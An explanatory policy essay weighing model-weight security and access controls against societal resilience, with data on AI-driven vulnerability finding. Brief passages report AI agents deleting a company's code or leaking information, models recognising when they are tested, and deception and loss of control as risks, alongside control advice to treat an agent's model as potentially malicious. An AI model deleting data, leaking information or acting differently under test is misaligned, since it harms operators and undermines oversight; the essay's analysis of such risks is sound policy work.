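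One argument against involving governments in securing models is their own security record. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It also warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations. Government vetting could exclude talented foreign researchers, and government control of the secure sites would give the state more power. The state is also a customer with its own aims, and Basumallik and colleagues recall that the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over contract terms in February 2026.

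These objections are strong against a government running frontier laboratories, but much weaker against it sharing intelligence about spies, helping with vetting or testing a company's defences. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something close to this. Developers would secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside, publish an outline of their security and share the details with a designated agency. They would also test their defences regularly and be able to report distillation to the agency.

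Such an arrangement would leave companies in charge, so it would need a legal minimum to address the incentive problem. If the reported ratings are right, legislators could fairly soon require developers of the most capable models to meet level 3 and plan for higher levels. Requiring level 5 immediately would achieve little, because even the task force preparing for it does not expect it to be ready before 2028.

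## The case for strengthening society's defences instead

Even if good security stops a thief from copying a model, another developer can train an equally capable one a few months later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should put less effort into controlling who has powerful AI and more into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from any AI system. They proposed this in *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in a May 2026 essay, both for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The later essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

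### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation", from nuclear arms control, for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences to build models, bans on publishing weights and export controls on chips. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck in AI, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

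Advanced chips are an important point of control because few companies can make them. But a chip shortage mainly limits who can train the next leading model, and does much less to contain abilities that smaller models can already reproduce. In a working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) estimates that the best Chinese models, many of them open, usually trail the leading ones by six months to a year, and notes that some recent ones compete with the leaders on certain tasks. Restricting access therefore probably delays the spread of these abilities by months. A government that wanted a delay of years would have to ban open-weight models and limit access to hosted ones too.

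If access controls are the main defence, a single leak or a cheaper training method can defeat them everywhere at once. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so one failure does less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks an employee into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training target the fraud itself, and they work just as well when a person wrote the message.

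### What controls would cost if AI proves ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some government intervention. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Licensing every new model would rank much higher.

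They offer two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a fair warning about overreach. But encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that is good at hacking helps attackers more directly.

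If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, controls designed for superintelligence could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect fewer companies to remain in the market under such controls, so thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the deep access that safety work requires. Defenders could lose useful tools, while determined attackers trained their own. Controls would also give more power to a handful of companies and officials, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for surveillance, exploitation or attacks on democracy than about AI escaping control.

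The same measure can therefore reduce the danger in one future and increase it in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can decide by multiplying probabilities by losses, as in the earlier timing formula, because there is no record of similar events to estimate the probabilities from. The two would instead choose measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't automatically favour resilience, because leaving powerful models unrestricted also rests on an assumption that could prove badly wrong.

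### Resilience in practice

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the early internet as a precedent for strengthening software defences. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying people who reported them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Since then, automated tools have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best.

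That precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. Epoch AI's review found that Claude Mythos Preview's clearest advance was turning flaws into working attacks, which helps defenders less than finding flaws does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for such organisations, and rewards for experts who find flaws in systems outside the technology industry.

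Rescorla would prioritise critical systems and widely used open-source software without a large company behind it. He also suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Developers recently used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the safer language Rust in under two weeks. But nobody can easily review that much new code, so it is unclear how much security such rewriting adds.

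Biological defences would focus on the physical steps that come after a weapon is designed, as Wang and colleagues also propose. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to make hazardous compounds with AI's help and report where the controls failed. Their idea of resilience therefore includes preventing attacks as well as recovering from them.

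Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, makes the most detailed proposals for critical infrastructure. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he recommends that operators keep manual controls and alternative communications in case an AI system fails. Rate limits could stop a faulty agent from placing thousands of orders when its user wanted one. Data centres should be able to shut off one customer's AI without cutting off everyone else, which is hard now because many customers share a building. State and local officials should also find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to order a shutdown.

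### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson bases his case on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts are tightly linked, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable agents to such systems, so Jackson expects frequent AI accidents, most of them far short of catastrophe. He describes four possible futures, ranging from one in which AI's benefits greatly exceed its damage to one in which the reverse is true.

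A country that gets advanced AI first might therefore not gain the most from it. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that starts later but suffers 5% less damage. Suppose AI brings the leading country $100 billion in benefits and $95 billion in damage each year, a net gain of $5 billion. The runner-up starts three years later with the same benefits but $90.25 billion in damage, so it gains $9.75 billion a year. Its total gain overtakes the leader's a little more than three years after it starts.

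The result depends on damage being almost as large as the benefits. If the leader suffered only $20 billion in damage a year, the runner-up would need 240 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in the more favourable futures. Most of the accidents he cites were small, such as agents that deleted a company's code or leaked information, so a government cannot yet tell which calculation is closer to the truth. His practical advice is easier to accept than the prediction about who will win, because fallbacks and rate limits help even a country that gains no lead from them.

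### Why governments underinvest

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have not paid for more resilience because it requires so many people to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must share information, and thousands of hospitals, schools and companies must act on it. They write that this is very difficult in the United States, where procedures have accumulated and there are many opportunities to block a decision. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the burden falls on the businesses that seem to be creating the danger.

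Jackson finds another reason in studies of security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may hesitate to protect itself if an attack can still reach it through a careless supplier. Each company then waits for the others, although all of them would be safer if they acted together. Shared standards or public money can get them to act, but both require the kind of government action that has been missing.

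### Whether software defence kept pace in 2026

Software security is the best available test of this programme, because attackers and defenders already use similar models and some of the results are public. The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to early November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck. A low exploitation rate would be only partly reassuring if the total kept growing. For example, if attackers exploited 1% of flaws and the total grew from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

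Large software companies have engineers to patch their products. Microsoft, for example, releases patches every month, though its customers still have to install them. A patch can also show attackers where to look for weaknesses. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that a growing share of patches later prove incomplete or can be bypassed.

Repair is harder for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models to secure their own products. Anthropic also searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

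| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At the pace of those five months, the projects would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. But many of the reports were recent, and some describe flaws that hardly matter.

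VulnCheck, which is critical of Glasswing, counted only 217 repairs, a figure that Poireault (2026) brought to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The numbers differ because VulnCheck used the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the larger total covers any flaw for which a repair appeared after the report. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that this applies whether or not the affected project replied. Someone else's report may have prompted some of those repairs. But neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, so the public record probably understates what Glasswing achieved.

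Human review is the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November the models had found 37,966. Anthropic puts the accuracy of its findings at 94.2%, but Cornelißen notes that this figure covers only the roughly one-sixth of findings that outside security firms have checked. The figure also counts duplicates as correct.

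The volunteers who maintain the software have to sort out the rest. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner about curl, the code library, the maintainers found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to VulnCheck. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

Checking each finding before reporting it seems to help a great deal. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that sends projects a reproducible demonstration with every report, and he says the projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has an interest in that comparison, just as VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has an interest in criticising Anthropic. But the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that checking deserves more money than further searching.

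The evidence from attackers is mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger is as great as the company warns. However, a defender found these flaws first, so they reveal little about the flaws attackers find themselves. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 public attack programs and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Fake attack programs written by AI are now common, so the number of working attacks has probably risen less than this count suggests.

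Firefox is the most encouraging case. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly serious, equal to almost a fifth of the highly serious flaws it repaired in all of 2025. Mythos later found 271 more, but Rescorla points out that Mozilla had early access to that model. He argues that unless defenders have a head start, attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws before defenders can install repairs, and he thinks the present situation favours attackers.

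Defence has therefore kept up best where an organisation has enough engineers and gets access to the model first. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can strengthen defenders and that Glasswing alone is not enough. But the Firefox result came partly from restricting access, the policy they trust least. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access in October through three tiers for defenders. The experts Todd cites still considered repair the bottleneck.

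### Harms that resilience may not cover

Better vaccines and hospitals would limit the deaths from an engineered pandemic, but nobody can reverse those deaths the way a company can restore a database from a backup. Jackson expects resilience to be critical in the early phase of a pandemic caused by AI-assisted terrorism, before other responses are available. He also points out that Covid-19 showed how hard it is to build such capacity. Against irreversible harms like these, people who favour resilience have to rely mostly on preventive measures such as DNA screening, which a few suppliers that do not screen can undermine. That is a good reason to also restrict a model that would make such an attack much easier.

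A more general problem is that restricted access may give defenders only months, while hospitals and volunteer projects may need years to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat the short delay as a reason to invest in resilience, but slow repairs also make the delay more valuable. Their explanation of why governments underinvest also weakens the case for their programme, because if Congress cannot organise the work, a government that gives up restrictions in favour of resilience may end up with neither.

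The most basic objection is that resilience depends on someone being in charge of the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same defences would also protect people from a system that acts against its operators. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

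They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. For example, an organisation would not give more responsibility to a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too.

The asteroid comparison is imperfect because AI risk, unlike an asteroid's path, depends on how companies build and use the technology. The argument about earning trust assumes that good behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones. Evidence from 2026 weakens that assumption, since models increasingly recognise tests, and Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom because it was more capable. None of the resulting incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they do not refute the claim that the risk is speculative, but they do show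 that organisations extend trust faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Some resilience measures would still help. Rescorla advises engineers to assume that the model inside an agent is as malicious as possible and to limit the damage it could do. This approach works well for a hospital or a bank, which can give an agent a narrow job. It is harder for an AI developer whose agents help build the next model, because that work requires access to the developer's most sensitive code and computers. Such a developer has to rely on its own controls, which resilience elsewhere in society cannot replace.

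### Measures worth having under either view

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and think three would help however AI develops. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, technical experts in government and transparency from developers. The third is direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and support for defenders who adopt AI. They acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes open model releases and wide access to AI, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

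People who want rules for frontier developers already support much of this list. Jackson writes that his case for resilience is not an argument against prevention. The table compares some of the main measures under the two views.

| Measure | If AI is an ordinary technology | If AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Show how AI causes harm in practice | Give early warning of misbehaviour |
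| Money to check and repair open-source software | Prevents ordinary break-ins | Leaves a rogue system fewer ways to spread |
| Narrow permissions and manual fallbacks | Limit the damage from accidents | Limit what a hostile agent can reach |
| DNA screening | Stops attackers, with or without AI | Also blocks a system that places orders |
| Short head start for defenders | Helps if they use it for repairs | Helps, but only for months |
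| Open release of the strongest models | Spreads power and aids research | Cannot be undone |
| Licences for all powerful models | Concentrate power in a few companies | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities |

The first four measures are worth having on either view, and none requires a definition of AGI. Reporting duties are the cheapest, and California has already adopted them in a narrow form. Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but in May Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for concrete federal action on them.

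A short head start also has some support on both sides, but its value depends on defenders using the time to fix flaws. If Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for six months and nobody had fixed anything, attackers would have found the same flaws six months later. A government that asks developers to delay a release should therefore pay for checking and repair during the delay, starting with hospitals, utilities and the volunteer projects they depend on.

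The last two measures remain in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously pursue open releases now and change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could change that policy later, but it could not undo the releases already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a better way to decide individual cases, based on how much a new open model would add to what people can already do. A model that is no better at hacking than existing open ones adds little danger, so its developer can publish it. A model that would be the first to let any user break into hospital computer systems should stay closed until hospitals have had time to fix them.
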